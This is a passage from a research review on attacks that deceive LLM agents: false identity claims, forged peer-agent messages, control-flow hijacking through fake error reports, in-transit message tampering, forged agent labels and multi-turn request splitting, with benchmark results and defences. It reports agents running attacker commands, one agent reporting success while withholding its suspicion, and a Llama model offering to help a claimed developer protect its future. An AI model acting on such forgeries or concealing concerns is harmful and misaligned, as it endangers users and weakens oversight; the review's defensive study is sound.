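The researchers found that more capable models were generally easier to attack, because the attacker's tasks also require skill with tools. False claims to be the user did not follow this pattern. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 completed similar shares of their ordinary tasks under attack (84% and 86%), but the false claim succeeded 0.3% of the time against GPT-5 and 65.6% of the time against DeepSeek-V3.1. A simple claim in a tool's reply may rarely work against newer models, although GPT-5.4 still followed the more elaborate forgeries that Edelman and colleagues built.

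### When a model sets its own identity test

Both benchmarks tested whether the agent obeyed, and neither asked it to verify anything. Abbas and Xu (2026) examined what happens when a model doubts a claim and the user then invites it to check whether the claim is true. In *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer*, they tested ChatGPT, Claude, Qwen3.7-Plus and Mistral Medium 3.5 through their ordinary chat interfaces, and Llama 3.2 on a Windows computer.

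The experimenters began the conversation with each of the four hosted models by claiming to have been on the team that built it and asking whether it could verify this from the conversation alone. All four replied that they could not. Llama, which went through a longer version of the procedure, also rejected the bare claim. The experimenters then asked the model to write ten questions that would distinguish an original developer from an ordinary user. If the model did so, they supplied answers they had prepared outside the conversation from public documentation and general engineering knowledge, and asked for one of three verdicts: verified, not verified or cannot verify. They never supplied an employee record, a login or any other credential.

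Claude refused to set a test, explaining that it could ask about internal details but had no authoritative source to check the answers against. ChatGPT asked questions, mostly about public matters such as the person's role and the period of development, but said that the answers could show only knowledge and that it could not verify the person's identity.

The other three models accepted the claim. Qwen asked about its training data, code settings and sub-teams, judged that the answers went beyond public knowledge, and declared the user verified. It then welcomed the user back and offered to help with the codebase. Mistral asked for an undisclosed dataset and proprietary metrics, among other things, and found the answers consistent with what a developer would know. Llama concluded that it was talking to its original developer and, after one more question about the user's intentions, proposed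 working together to protect its future.

Abbas and Xu write the procedure as three steps, in which M is the model, U the user, R the claimed role, Q the questions and A the answers:

M(R) → Q

U(Q) → A

M(Q, A) → Auth(U, R)

The model writes the questions, decides what counts as a good answer, and concludes from its own grading that U holds the role R, all without any evidence from outside the conversation. A bank that asks a caller for a security word also relies on knowledge, but the bank has the correct word on file, and the customer chose it so that other people would not know it. Mistral had no record to check against when it asked for the name of an undisclosed dataset. It could judge only whether the answer sounded right, and an invented name might have sounded as plausible as the real one.

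Even true answers would have proved little. A true answer is evidence of identity only to the extent that an impostor is less likely to give it than the real person, and here the people answering were impostors. An attacker can get answers from public documents, leaks, an indiscreet colleague or another language model. Harder questions still don't connect an answer to a particular person. The payments agent would have the same problem if it asked a supposed finance director about last quarter's invoices, particularly if the impostor had already obtained some of the company's files.

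Accepting the claim did not appear to widen the user's permissions. When asked whether anything had changed, Qwen and Mistral answered that the user had gained no hidden mode, new tools or access to private information. This is weak evidence, since the experimenters did not try requests that these models would previously have refused. They did try such requests with Llama, which still refused to give server names, internal addresses or keys, although it now claimed to see details of its own operation. Some of these details were wrong, such as the kind of computer it was running on, and Abbas and Xu treat its other claims as unsupported statements rather than leaked secrets.

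A chat model with no privileged tools can give an impostor little. The danger Abbas and Xu describe arises when a harness copies the model's verdict on a user's identity to a place where other agents rely on it. For example, an orchestrator might question an impostor, accept the claim, and write in its conversation summary that the finance director's identity is verified. The payments agent later reads the summary and cannot tell that only a language model verified the identity. The study did not observe such a transfer. To prevent it, the paper proposes that every stored role include its issuing authority, a level of assurance and an expiry date, and that text written by a model never be able to create or upgrade these entries.

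The experiment is very small, covering five models and one claimed role, with one sequence of messages described for each model and no repetitions reported. The models gave different answers because they were asked different questions, and no version numbers are given for ChatGPT and Claude. The experiment shows that the failure can happen in current products, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

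### When the records contradict the claim

The models that Abbas and Xu tested had no records to consult, but many business agents do. In *KC-Bench*, Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether such agents catch an impostor whose details are wrong, using 93 customer-service tasks for an online shop. A simulated customer gave the email address of an existing account but the wrong name for it. The agent could use its tools to look up the account in the shop's database of 500 users and 1,000 orders. Its instructions required the email address, name and postcode to match before it disclosed anything or changed an order, but did not warn it that the tasks contained mismatches.

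To pass, an agent had to point out the conflict explicitly and avoid exposing or altering protected data. After human checks of the results, Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 73.1% of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 65.2% and GLM-5.2 62.0%. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash both passed 50.5%, GLM-4.5-Air 46.2%, MiniMax-M3 38.0%, Qwen3.5-35B 19.4% and gpt-oss-120b 11.8%. In some of the failed tasks, the agent gave the impostor a customer's address or order history. In others, it disclosed nothing but never mentioned the conflict.

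Lyu and colleagues say that neither overload nor similarity between the names explains the failures. They report that agents missed the mismatch about as often when the customer had one simple query as when there were three returns to process, and about as often when the false name was nothing like the real one. They give no separate figures for these comparisons.

The benchmark's other tasks suggest that agents generally defer to confident statements. In 27 tasks, the user gave the wrong birthplace for a historical figure, and the best model handled only seven of them correctly. The agents tended to reason properly once the user sounded less certain, which suggests that they had the right knowledge but did not use it to question the user. An impostor who states a name confidently may benefit from the same deference. However, a model's deference can differ between kinds of false claim. MiniMax-M3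 had the best score on false facts about the world, 67.6%, but one of the weaker scores on mismatched customers.

A few lines of ordinary code could compare the name with the account and reject every mismatch. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend that real systems check identity and permissions in the tools rather than rely on the model to do it.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave. OpenAI revised its document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. In the announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argued that models need good judgement in situations their instructions do not address, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight.

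The Spec sets out authority in what OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* calls a chain of command. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work subject to both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the revised Spec with the previous version and found this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged. The Spec itself is still the only source of instructions at the highest level, which OpenAI calls root.

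Under that last rule, someone who writes in a chat that they work for OpenAI cannot issue a root-level instruction even if the claim is true, so the model does not need to decide whether to believe it.

The chain of command helps less with the other cases. It ranks a developer above a user, which gives a user a reason to pose as the developer, but the model can use this ranking to settle a conflict only after it knows who gave each instruction. The chain of command also has no separate level for an administrator or a finance director. If a company wants its orchestrator to treat the finance director differently from a clerk, the developer has to write that into the application's instructions and find a way to tell the two apart.

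Mowshowitz notes that the 2026 revision now lists manipulation by third parties separately from harmful instructions by users or developers. Under new guidance in the revision, a model may use earlier conversations and stored memories to work out what a person wants, but should not let them override the details of a request or reveal private information. A false identity stored in a model's memory would be part of that context, so the guidance limits the damage only if the model also checks where the memory came from.

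Mowshowitz contrasts the Spec, which consists of principles and rules of action, with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. This matters for unverified claims because a rule can make a claimed rank irrelevant, whereas an appeal to character leaves more to the model's judgement. In the experiment by Abbas and Xu, both companies' models avoided the false verdict, Claude by refusing the test and ChatGPT by limiting what the test could prove. The experiment does not link either response to the company's document.

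Written rules describe what a developer intends, but models do not always follow them. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In KC-Bench, agents had a clear written rule that the customer's details must agree, but most of the models failed at least a third of the tasks.

### How far to trust an unverified claim

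Agents have good reason to give claims of identity some credit, because most people who say they are the finance director, a nurse or the owner of an account are telling the truth. An agent that always demands proof wastes their time or leaves them without help. In an earlier version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) listed among its aims both empowering developers and users and preventing serious harm to users or others, and an agent that believes no one serves only the second aim.

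Zhang and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much suspicion can reduce an agent's usefulness. They added a detector that screens an agent's interactions with tools for signs of risk. Averaged over all twelve attacks, the detector reduced the attack success rate from 40.4% to 28.7%, but it also reduced the share of users' tasks that the agents completed from 56.5% to 48.9%. With GPT-5, task completion fell by 14 percentage points, while the attack success rate fell by only 4.

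How much trust is reasonable depends on the stakes. Let p be the share of claims that are false, L the loss from acting on a false one, and c the cost of turning away an honest person. Acting on an unverified claim is worthwhile on average only if

p × L < (1 − p) × c

If turning away the real finance director costs the company $20 in wasted time, and letting an impostor change the supplier's bank account costs it the $48,000 invoice, the company should act on the claim only if fewer than about one in 2,400 such claims are false. If the same person asks how the invoice system works, the loss from a false claim is close to zero, so the agent can answer almost anyone. For the same reason, the agent can safely accept a claim that asks for less access, such as one from someone who says they are a temporary clerk and should not see salaries.

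The calculation favours the honest user more than it should, because p does not stay fixed. A false claim is easy to make, and an impostor who fails can claim a different role or try another agent. Once people learn that a particular claim works, more of those making it will be impostors. That most claims are true today is therefore a poor reason to grant a valuable permission to anyone who makes one.

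The agent also has options besides believing the claim or refusing the request. It can ask the person to log in, or call the finance director on a number the company already has, which delays an honest user by a few minutes. Abbas and Xu argue that without a trusted signal, the only sound conclusion about identity is "cannot verify", but an agent can reach that conclusion and still be helpful. It can consider a claimed role when deciding how technical an explanation should be, and ignore it when deciding whether to send the payroll file.

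KC-Bench, TAMAS and MCP Security Bench offer little guidance on how to balance rejecting false claims against accepting true ones, because a model could do well on all three by distrusting everyone. Every shop task in KC-Bench contains a mismatch, so the scores do not show how often the same agents would obstruct a customer whose details match. TAMAS and MCP Security Bench do not compare an agent's response to a false claim with its response to a true one.

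## Posing as a fellow agent

Unlike an outsider who poses as the user or an administrator, one who poses as a fellow agent often doesn't need to claim any authority, because agents routinely accept work from each other. For example, if a payments agent carries out instructions from an orchestrator, a false instruction to change a supplier's bank account looks like any other assignment.

### Why agents comply with their peers

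Designers of multi-agent systems divide the work by role, so each agent has only part of the information. For example, a payments agent receives the orchestrator's order to pay an invoice but not the conversation in which an employee requested the payment, so it cannot check whether the order matches the request. *Hijacking multi-agent systems in your PajaMAS* (2025), by the security company Trail of Bits, says such systems are hard to secure partly because the agents do not all have the same context or security controls.

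Developers also tell agents to expect orders from each other. For example, a subagent's standing instructions may say that other agents will ask it to complete specific operations. A harmful request from a peer then has the same form as a legitimate one, whereas an invoice should not contain orders at all.

Agents could check each order before acting on it, but checking takes time and sometimes stops legitimate work. In one experiment described below, a rule requiring subagents to check before every change raised the average time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports that, across several models and frameworks, agents completed more tasks when they trusted each other more, but also exposed more sensitive information. A company therefore has a reason to make its agents trust each other, and an impostor benefits from that trust.

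### A harmful command from a peer

Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025), in *The Dark Side of LLMs*, examined whether models obey a command from a peer agent that they would refuse from another source. They tested 18 models current in July 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The harmful command installed software that gave an attacker remote control of the computer, and it reached the models in three ways. In the first, the user sent it directly to an agent that could run commands. In the second, the researchers hid it in a document that such an agent retrieved while answering an innocent question. In the third, one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent, which could run it.

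All 18 models ran the command when a peer agent asked, 17 when the user asked, and 15 when they found it in a document. Llama 4 refused to run it for the user or from a document but ran it for the peer. Lupinacci and colleagues conclude that models treat other agents as inherently trustworthy and that safety training has mostly prepared them for dealing with people.

The figure of 100% depends on how the researchers counted. They wrote six versions of the attack, ran each up to three times, and called a model vulnerable if a single run succeeded. In the detailed results, models sometimes refused a peer. Across the 108 combinations of model and version, the attack worked in about 81% through a peer, 74% through the user and 58% through a document. Some cautious models complied much more often with a peer than with the user. Claude 4 Sonnet ran four of the six versions for a peer but only one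 for the user. Llama 3.3 70B, however, ran five for a peer and all six for the user.

Besides the sender, the experiment also changed the text around the command and the receiving agent's instructions. The user's prompt and the poisoned document surrounded the command with text urging the model to act at once or to ignore what it knew, which might well make a model suspicious. The second agent in the pair usually received the bare command, and its standing instructions told it that other agents would invoke it. The researchers did not test a user who sends the same bare command to an agent with the same instructions, so the results cannot show whether the agent complied because it trusted a peer or because the message lacked warning signs.

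In this experiment, a genuine fellow agent passed on the command under its own name. But the second agent could not check who had sent the message, so an impostor who could write to it under that name would probably have been just as effective.

The researchers repeated the test on three models, giving the second agent a narrower tool for checking whether another computer was reachable. When the user or a document supplied the command, the models still passed it to the tool along with the address, and the command ran. When a peer supplied it, all three models extracted the address and dropped the rest. But all three ran a peer's command again when the tool was a file-search program whose options include launching other programs.

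### When a genuine agent relays an attacker's text

An orchestrator decides what to do next partly based on its subagents' progress reports, including error messages. *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) calls these reports metadata, to distinguish them from the data the user asked for. The paper's attack, control-flow hijacking, disguises the attacker's text as metadata to change which agent acts next and what it does.

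In the simplest case, the user asks the system to show the contents of a file, and the orchestrator gives the job to a file agent. The attacker has written the file to look like an error report, with a false explanation that the system must run the file to open it. The file agent returns this text as its result. The orchestrator mistakes it for the file agent's own error report and orders another agent to run the file. The attack exploits the orchestrator's ability to act on error reports, which it needs to recover from real errors.

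Triedman and colleagues describe the file agent as a confused deputy that launders the attacker's request. The message really does come from the file agent, so a check of the sender's identity would pass, but the orchestrator is wrong about who wrote the words. If a supplier's invoice contained a false system notice that the supplier's bank details had to be updated before payment, the agent that read the invoice could relay the notice in the same way.

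The researchers tested the attack on three frameworks, using two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini) and two Google models (Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro). In the main experiment, a web page led the system to download and run a program that gave the attacker control of the computer. The researchers ran each combination of model and framework 60 times, with two wordings of the user's request and three kinds of false error. For comparison, they tried three older prompt injections and a direct request from the user to run harmful code.

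| Framework and arrangement | Control-flow hijacking | Older prompt injections | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, orchestrator with a task ledger | 58% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, orchestrator without a ledger | 64% | not tested | 1% |
| AutoGen, fixed order | 58% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT | 45% | 0% | 50% |

These figures are the researchers' own averages over models. A simple mean of their per-model figures is higher in most rows and reaches 76.5% for the fixed order. Every attempt succeeded with GPT-4o-mini in the fixed order. The two Gemini models accounted for 61 of the 67 direct requests that led to harmful code, which explains the high figure for MetaGPT.

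The near-zero results for prompt injection do not show that multi-agent systems resist it. The researchers took their three injections from earlier work and did not try forgeries as elaborate as those Edelman and colleagues later built. Trail of Bits treats hijacking as a variant of prompt injection that targets control flow. The false error messages that Zhang and colleagues tried on single agents rely on much the same deception.

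The attack could also steal data. On CrewAI, it made the system assemble a profile of the user from stored personal information and send it to the attacker. This worked in 3–65% of attempts, depending on the models and on whether the attack arrived in a local file or a web page. Stealing data required more steps than running a program and usually succeeded less often.

Some runs show why one agent's refusal or suspicion may not protect the system. In an AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce harmful code. The file agent then wrote its own version, with a comment warning that nobody should execute it, and the agent in charge of running code executed it. In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings beside it, but reported success to the orchestrator without passing on its suspicion. The orchestrator then ordered it to run the code.

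Trail of Bits reproduced the attack in Google's Agent Development Kit and traced it to high-privilege agents trusting unchecked output from low-privilege ones. In one demonstration, a language model screened all incoming web content. The attacker got past it by putting the instructions in the URL, which the user had supplied and the model did not check. Trail of Bits recommends that the harness attach a record of origin to each input, extend the record as the input passes between agents, and block forbidden transitions without using a model to decide. Such a rule would prevent text from a supplier's invoice from leading to a change of bank details, whichever agent relayed it.

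### Messages altered in transit

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who controls no agent but can intercept the messages that one agent receives. The paper calls this an agent-in-the-middle attack. The attacker's own language model processes the intercepted messages, assesses how well its last attempt worked, and writes new instructions for the victim. The victim receives these instructions through the channel that normally carries other agents' messages, and passes on their effects in its replies.

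The researchers tested the attack on systems in which every agent ran on GPT-4o. The goal was either to make the system refuse the user's task or to make it produce a particular wrong output, such as an answer letter that was not among a multiple-choice question's options, or a program with an added function that scans the names of the user's files. Across two frameworks, four arrangements of agents and four sets of tasks, the attack succeeded between 40.7% and 99.3% of the time.

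The arrangement of the agents mattered most when the wrong output was easy to notice. In a chain, where each agent hears only from the one before it, the attacker changed the multiple-choice answers 77.4–93.1% of the time. When all the agents could talk to each other, the range was 43.9–72.6%, presumably because honest agents could object. Targeting the last speaker made up for much of this drop. In AutoGen, intercepting the messages to the third of three agents in such a discussion changed biology answers 95.3% of the time, compared with 43.9% for the second.

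The attack had very different success rates against two existing systems for writing software. Against MetaGPT, which is organised as a chain, it succeeded in at least 75.7% of cases no matter which agent's messages were intercepted. Against ChatDev, it never succeeded when it targeted the chief executive or chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45.4–69.3% of cases when it targeted the chief technology officer or programmer. He et al. attribute the failures to ChatDev's rules, which specify what each phase must produce and give agents no opportunity to add code in the early phases.

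It is uncertain how much of this success came from the colleague's name, since the researchers did not send the same instructions under a stranger's name. Wording clearly contributed. In the AutoGen discussions, the success rate for changing biology answers rose from 13.6% to 43.9% as the messages from the attacker's model included stronger claims of expertise, more evidence and a firmer tone. A trusted channel was therefore not enough to make the agents accept an obvious error, although even the least persuasive attacker got them to refuse the task 74.1% of the time.

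An openly persuasive message may not sound like the agent that supposedly sent it. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attack the Messages, Not the Agents*, addressed this by making smaller changes over several rounds. They trained a model to plan the sequence of changes and decide when to leave a message alone. Each altered message had to keep the original's tone and format, and two numerical similarity scores had to stay above set thresholds. A separate language model checked all the messages for consistency with the sender's characteristics, relevance to the task, and malicious or odd content.

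Yan and colleagues' attack succeeded in 71.8–95.3% of attempts across six sets of tasks and three arrangements. It scored 67.5–82.6 out of 100 for escaping the checker, compared with 12.1–48.5 for He and colleagues' attack in the same tests. The difference between the two attacks' success rates is harder to interpret, because Yan and colleagues' attacker chose its own goal for each task and could pick an easier one. Preserving the sender's manner helped the attack avoid detection. When the researchers dropped the requirement that the meaning stay close to the original, the attack succeeded about as often or slightly more often, but its score for escaping the checker fell to 49–54.

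Their checker ran on Llama 3.1 70B, so a stronger model might catch more. Still, the invoice fraud would require a smaller change than most changes in the experiment. If an attacker replaces only the account number in the orchestrator's genuine order, the style stays the same, and someone who sees only the message text would find nothing suspicious.

### TrustFork and displayed identity

An orchestrator choosing among subagents often sees a short description of each, which may include the model it runs on and the company that made it. An attacker who falsifies the identity shown there, for example by forging an agent card, might get work that would otherwise go to another agent. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, September 2026) presents TrustFork, a benchmark that measures what an orchestrator does once the false description is in place.

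The researchers began with 30 scenarios in which an attacker had planted something harmful, such as a web page with hidden instructions, a false entry in an agent's memory, or a poisoned skill (a package of instructions and scripts that an agent can load). They built 63 tasks from each scenario, 1,890 in total. Each task had an orchestrator and four subagents, labelled A to D. One subagent had a private goal that led it to disregard danger, pursue the attacker's aim or try to gain control of the work. The other three served the user.

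The orchestrator could not change files itself, so every change went through a subagent that it had authorised. Depending on the task, it had to consult at least one, exactly two or all four of the subagents. The subagents' descriptions either hid their identities or gave one of three details, truthfully or falsely: the exact model, its tier ("frontier" or "efficient"), or whether it belonged to the same model family as the orchestrator.

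Mao and colleagues tested 16 systems. Eight ran an orchestrator model under the OpenCode harness, four under OpenClaw and four under Pi. The orchestrators included GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3, which are much newer than the models in the hijacking experiments. Of 30,240 attempted runs, 27,826 met the rules on consultation. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged which agents had received work, whose advice the orchestrator had followed and what harm remained. On a sample of 96 runs, it agreed with human experts 92.7% of the time about whether a risky subagent had kept control after another subagent contradicted it.

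The next table gives results for the eight OpenCode systems. Each cell shows the share of tasks with true labels, then the share with false labels.

| What happened to the risky subagent | Family labels reversed | Model labels exchanged | Tier labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator obtained its response | 25.9% → 74.6% | not given | not given |
| The orchestrator consulted it first | not given | 21.9% → 33.5% | 12.3% → 33.9% |
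| It received part of the work | 62.3% → 77.7% | 64.2% → 79.1% | little overall change |
| The orchestrator adopted its advice | 55.4% → 70.4% | 56.2% → 70.8% | not given |
| Its response governed execution | 18.1% → 25.3% | not given | 14.6% → 18.5% |

The family labels had the most striking effect. When they were false, orchestrators obtained the risky response almost three times as often, and the response determined what the system did in about a quarter of tasks, up from under a fifth. However, the paper also reports that with true family labels, orchestrators obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks but adopted the risky subagent's advice in 55.4%. These figures must be based on different definitions or sets of tasks, but the paper does not explain the difference.

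### Whether the labels caused the change

Mao and colleagues attribute these shifts to the labels alone because a task can change a subagent's displayed identity without changing the model behind it. Their appendices give reason to doubt this. TrustFork has four designs for the pool of subagents, but each task uses only one. Some pools consist of four copies of one model and others mix model families. Some are at the orchestrator's own tier and others are at the other tier. Each scenario has 63 tasks, which is exactly the number of combinations of seven ways of displaying identity, three risky goals and three rules on consultation, so there are too few tasks to repeat each combination with every pool.

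Tasks with different labels may therefore run on different models. This happened in all three examples that the researchers chose to illustrate the effect of a label, and they acknowledge in the caption that each label changed "together with its assigned pool". In two of the three, the risky goal also moved to a different subagent, in one case from D to A. The orchestrators in the published case studies usually called A first, so the move from D to A could have given the risky subagent more work under any label.

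One example counts against the idea that orchestrators favour their own model family. With true labels, the risky subagent appeared as a member of the orchestrator's family and only reviewed a file. After the labels were changed, all four subagents appeared to come from other families, and the risky one gained control by receiving the job of setting up the system.

The share of risky responses obtained rose in every system the researchers compared, but this consistency is weaker evidence than it would normally be. Each task kept the same pool design in every scenario and system, so any bias in how the designs were matched with the labels would recur each time. The false family labels also changed the whole roster, whereas the attacker Mao and colleagues describe can alter only one subagent's identity or context.

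Labels probably have some effect, as the factions in Del Giudice and colleagues' experiments suggest. In mixed pools, TrustFork's orchestrators also gave subagents from their own family more than an even share of the work. The benchmark does not establish how large the effect is. Measuring it would require changing one label at a time while keeping the pool and the risky subagent's position and goal the same.

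### When another subagent objects

TrustFork's finding about contradicted advice does not depend on the labels. When another subagent returned evidence against the risky subagent's advice, the orchestrator still adopted that advice, or let it govern what the system did, in 72.0% of cases on average. The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100.0% and exceeded half in 14 of the 16 systems. GPT-5.6-Sol under OpenCode was among the lowest, at 48.6%.

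Mao and colleagues classify 760 of the benchmark's 27,826 valid runs (2.7%) as cases in which a subagent kept its authority after a contradiction. More often, no response was contradicted. Under OpenCode, 73.2% of tasks had no evidence against any response when the orchestrator could choose how many subagents to consult, compared with 48.8% when it had to consult all four.

Keeping a risky subagent in control also did not always lead to harm. Kimi-K2.6 acted on the risky response in every contradicted case, yet its end-of-task harm score was 13.6 out of 100, the second lowest under OpenCode. An attack can fail for other reasons, so an orchestrator that ignores warnings may still have a low harm score.

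Among tasks in which at least one subagent gave unsafe advice, consulting all four subagents reduced the share in which the orchestrator adopted it from 63.8% to 33.5%, but the share in which the danger reached the final state fell by only five percentage points. The extra responses often supported the unsafe advice as well as opposing it.

The timing of a correction mattered more. In tasks where all four subagents responded and one supplied contrary evidence, the danger reached the final state 13.4% of the time if the orchestrator changed course before the first action, and 56.5% of the time if it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, its effects remained in 96.1% of cases. For the invoice fraud, this suggests that the records agent's warning has to reach the orchestrator before the payments agent changes the account, since later disagreement is unlikely to reverse the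 change.

The harness affected whether such a warning reached the orchestrator. A safer response was visible to the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks under OpenCode and 51.3% under Pi, but in only 20.0% under OpenClaw. In one OpenClaw run, a subagent began to inspect a malicious package, but a usage limit kept its result from reaching the orchestrator. Another subagent installed the package in the meantime, and the orchestrator then checked only that the files were there.

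### Three defences against false labels

Mao and colleagues tested three defences under all three harnesses, with Minimax-M3 as the only orchestrator. The first hid the subagents' identities behind neutral letters and removed model names from their replies. The second attested each subagent's identity before the orchestrator chose a subagent. The third blocked every change to a file or setting until the subagent had done a fresh check. They scored each defence from 0 to 100 on eight measures, three of which appear below. Higher scores are worse. "Unearned authority" is the judge's rating of how far the orchestrator assigned work and control based on identity instead of evidence.

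| Harness and measure | No defence | Identity hidden | Identity attested | Check before action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode: harm at the end | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenCode: unearned authority | 4.7 | 4.6 | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| OpenCode: missed risks | 24.9 | 16.0 | 20.6 | 13.4 |
| OpenClaw: harm at the end | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| OpenClaw: unearned authority | 5.2 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 9.0 |
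| OpenClaw: missed risks | 25.7 | 19.5 | 26.6 | 32.0 |
| Pi: harm at the end | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |
| Pi: unearned authority | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 | 6.7 |
| Pi: missed risks | 23.1 | 14.0 | 15.1 | 15.2 |

Hiding identity improved results in 20 of the 24 combinations of harness and measure, more than either alternative did, and orchestrators overlooked fewer risks. But it slightly raised the harm at the end of the task under OpenCode and Pi. Unearned authority, the measure most directly related to labels, fell by only 0.1 to 0.4 points. If labels were the main reason this orchestrator trusted the wrong subagent, removing them should have had a larger effect.

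Attestation raised the final harm under all three harnesses, although only by 0.2 points under OpenClaw. The researchers explain that attestation leaves the label in place and makes it more credible. According to their appendix, the defence compared the provider and model that each subagent was really running with a trusted list and rejected any mismatch, but it did not test whether the label was true. The false labels in TrustFork never altered the underlying model, so a mislabelled subagent passed. A genuine model with a risky private goal also passed.

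The result is therefore a warning about attesting one fact while displaying another. It is weak evidence against checking identity in general, because no version of the defence compared the displayed name with the real one and corrected it. Attestation also improved six of the eight measures under Pi.

Requiring a check before each action improved six of the eight measures under OpenCode and Pi, but only two under OpenClaw, where orchestrators seldom received a safer response to begin with. The rule also left the checking to the same subagent that was about to act. According to the appendix, the harness allowed a change once that subagent had completed an approved read-only operation, and required another such operation before the next change. The check might help a careless subagent notice a danger, but a subagent pursuing the attacker's goal can read a file, ignore what it finds and continue.

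## Winning trust over many messages

An impostor can begin with harmless exchanges and leave the request that matters until later. Xu and colleagues asserted in their survey that impostors build trust this way over long periods, but cited no evidence.

Sending many messages could help an impostor for four separate reasons. An agent that has already complied may keep complying. The impostor may split a forbidden request into parts that each look innocuous. The agent may save a false identity in its memory and read it as fact in a later session. Or the impostor may behave well until the agent trusts them, then use that trust to get one valuable request granted. A high success rate at the end of a long conversation is not alone evidence for any of these, because the agent might have complied if asked at the start, so useful experiments compare a long approach with a short one.

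### Complying because it complied before

In psychology, the "foot in the door" effect is people's tendency to agree to a large request after agreeing to a small one. *Breaking ReAct Agents* (Nakash, Kour and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same effect in agents built on four models. It used a benchmark of 510 harmful instructions, such as an order to transfer money, hidden in material that the agent read through a tool. The harmful instruction alone succeeded 41.9% of the time on average. Placing an unrelated harmless request beside it, such as a simple sum, raised the average to 76.4% and the rate for GPT-4o-mini from 9.3% to 54.1%.

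Agents of this type write a short thought before each action. Nakash and colleagues argue that the agents assess safety mainly while writing that thought, and seldom reconsider once an action is in the plan. When the researchers wrote the harmful action into the agent's first thought, the attack succeeded 87.8% of the time on average, even without the harmless request.

The experiment is often relevant to impostors only by analogy, because both requests were in one piece of text and nobody built up trust over several messages. Earlier compliance also cannot fully explain the attack's success, because the attack beat the baseline even when the harmless request came later in the text and the agent was to carry it out last.

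A test on newer models, with real back-and-forth, found a much weaker effect. *TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulates an online shop whose assistant has 33 tools and a written policy. GPT-5.6 Sol plays a customer who cannot see the policy and wants something it forbids, such as a refund sent to an unapproved address. If the assistant keeps refusing, the customer finally asks for a remedy that the policy allows. The assistant fails if it uses a forbidden tool or if the shop's records end up wrong, for example because it never completed the permitted remedy. The table shows averages across six assistants, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

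| Customer's approach | Average messages from the customer | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Logical argument for the request | 4.1 | 21.0% |
| No set strategy | 4.5 | 20.5% |
| Harmless related topic, then gradual escalation | 5.2 | 20.3% |
| Small commitments leading to the request | 6.5 | 25.2% |
| Detailed story, with a new tactic after each refusal | 8.7 | 39.3% |
| The same, after an unrelated harmless task | 11.3 | 56.3% |

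Small commitments, the strategy closest to the foot-in-the-door technique, raised the failure rate by less than five percentage points compared with a customer with no strategy. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 22.2% either way. Gradual escalation from a harmless topic did not raise the rate on average. A believable story and a refusal to give up raised it far more. These results give little support to the idea that working up to a request is what makes an agent give in, although the table has no single-message baseline, since even the customer with no strategy sent several messages.

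### Splitting the request

An impostor might ask the payments agent to add a backup account to a supplier's record and later ask it to make that account the default, and each request would look routine.

Two papers compare attacks spread over several messages with single-message baselines. In *Unsafer in Many Turns*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each of 365 harmful tasks for agents with real tools as a short series of requests with the same goal. Across six models, the rewritten versions succeeded 16 percentage points more often on average. The rise was smallest for DeepSeek-V3.2, at 8.8 points, and largest for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, where the success rate went from about 45% to 72%. For GPT-5.2, which reasons before it acts, the rate still rose by 14.2 points. *Helpful to a Fault*, which gives its simulated attacker a harmless persona and a step-by-step plan, also reports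 that agents completed substantially more illicit tasks than with single prompts.

The attack sequences in Li and colleagues' benchmark were short, averaging just over three requests. Only 30% divided the task into pieces, while the rest hid the harmful step behind an extra layer, such as an innocent name that the agent resolved later. The two methods worked about equally well on Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a smaller test on the same model, inserting unrelated simple tasks between the steps also raised the success rate, so part of the benefit may come from hiding the request among other work.

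Splitting a request into smaller steps hides what the agent is being asked to do. It would work as well for a dishonest clerk using their own name as for a stranger posing as the finance director. It helps impersonators because companies tend to demand proof of identity only for sensitive actions, so nobody asks for proof if no single step looks sensitive.

A safeguard that checks one message at a time has the same weakness. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a monitor for agents' tool calls that caught none of 95 critical turns when it had no memory of the session. Given four simple features of the session's history, it caught all 95 and raised no false alarms on 25 legitimate cases. With so few legitimate cases, the true false-alarm rate could still be around 10%.

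### A false identity in memory

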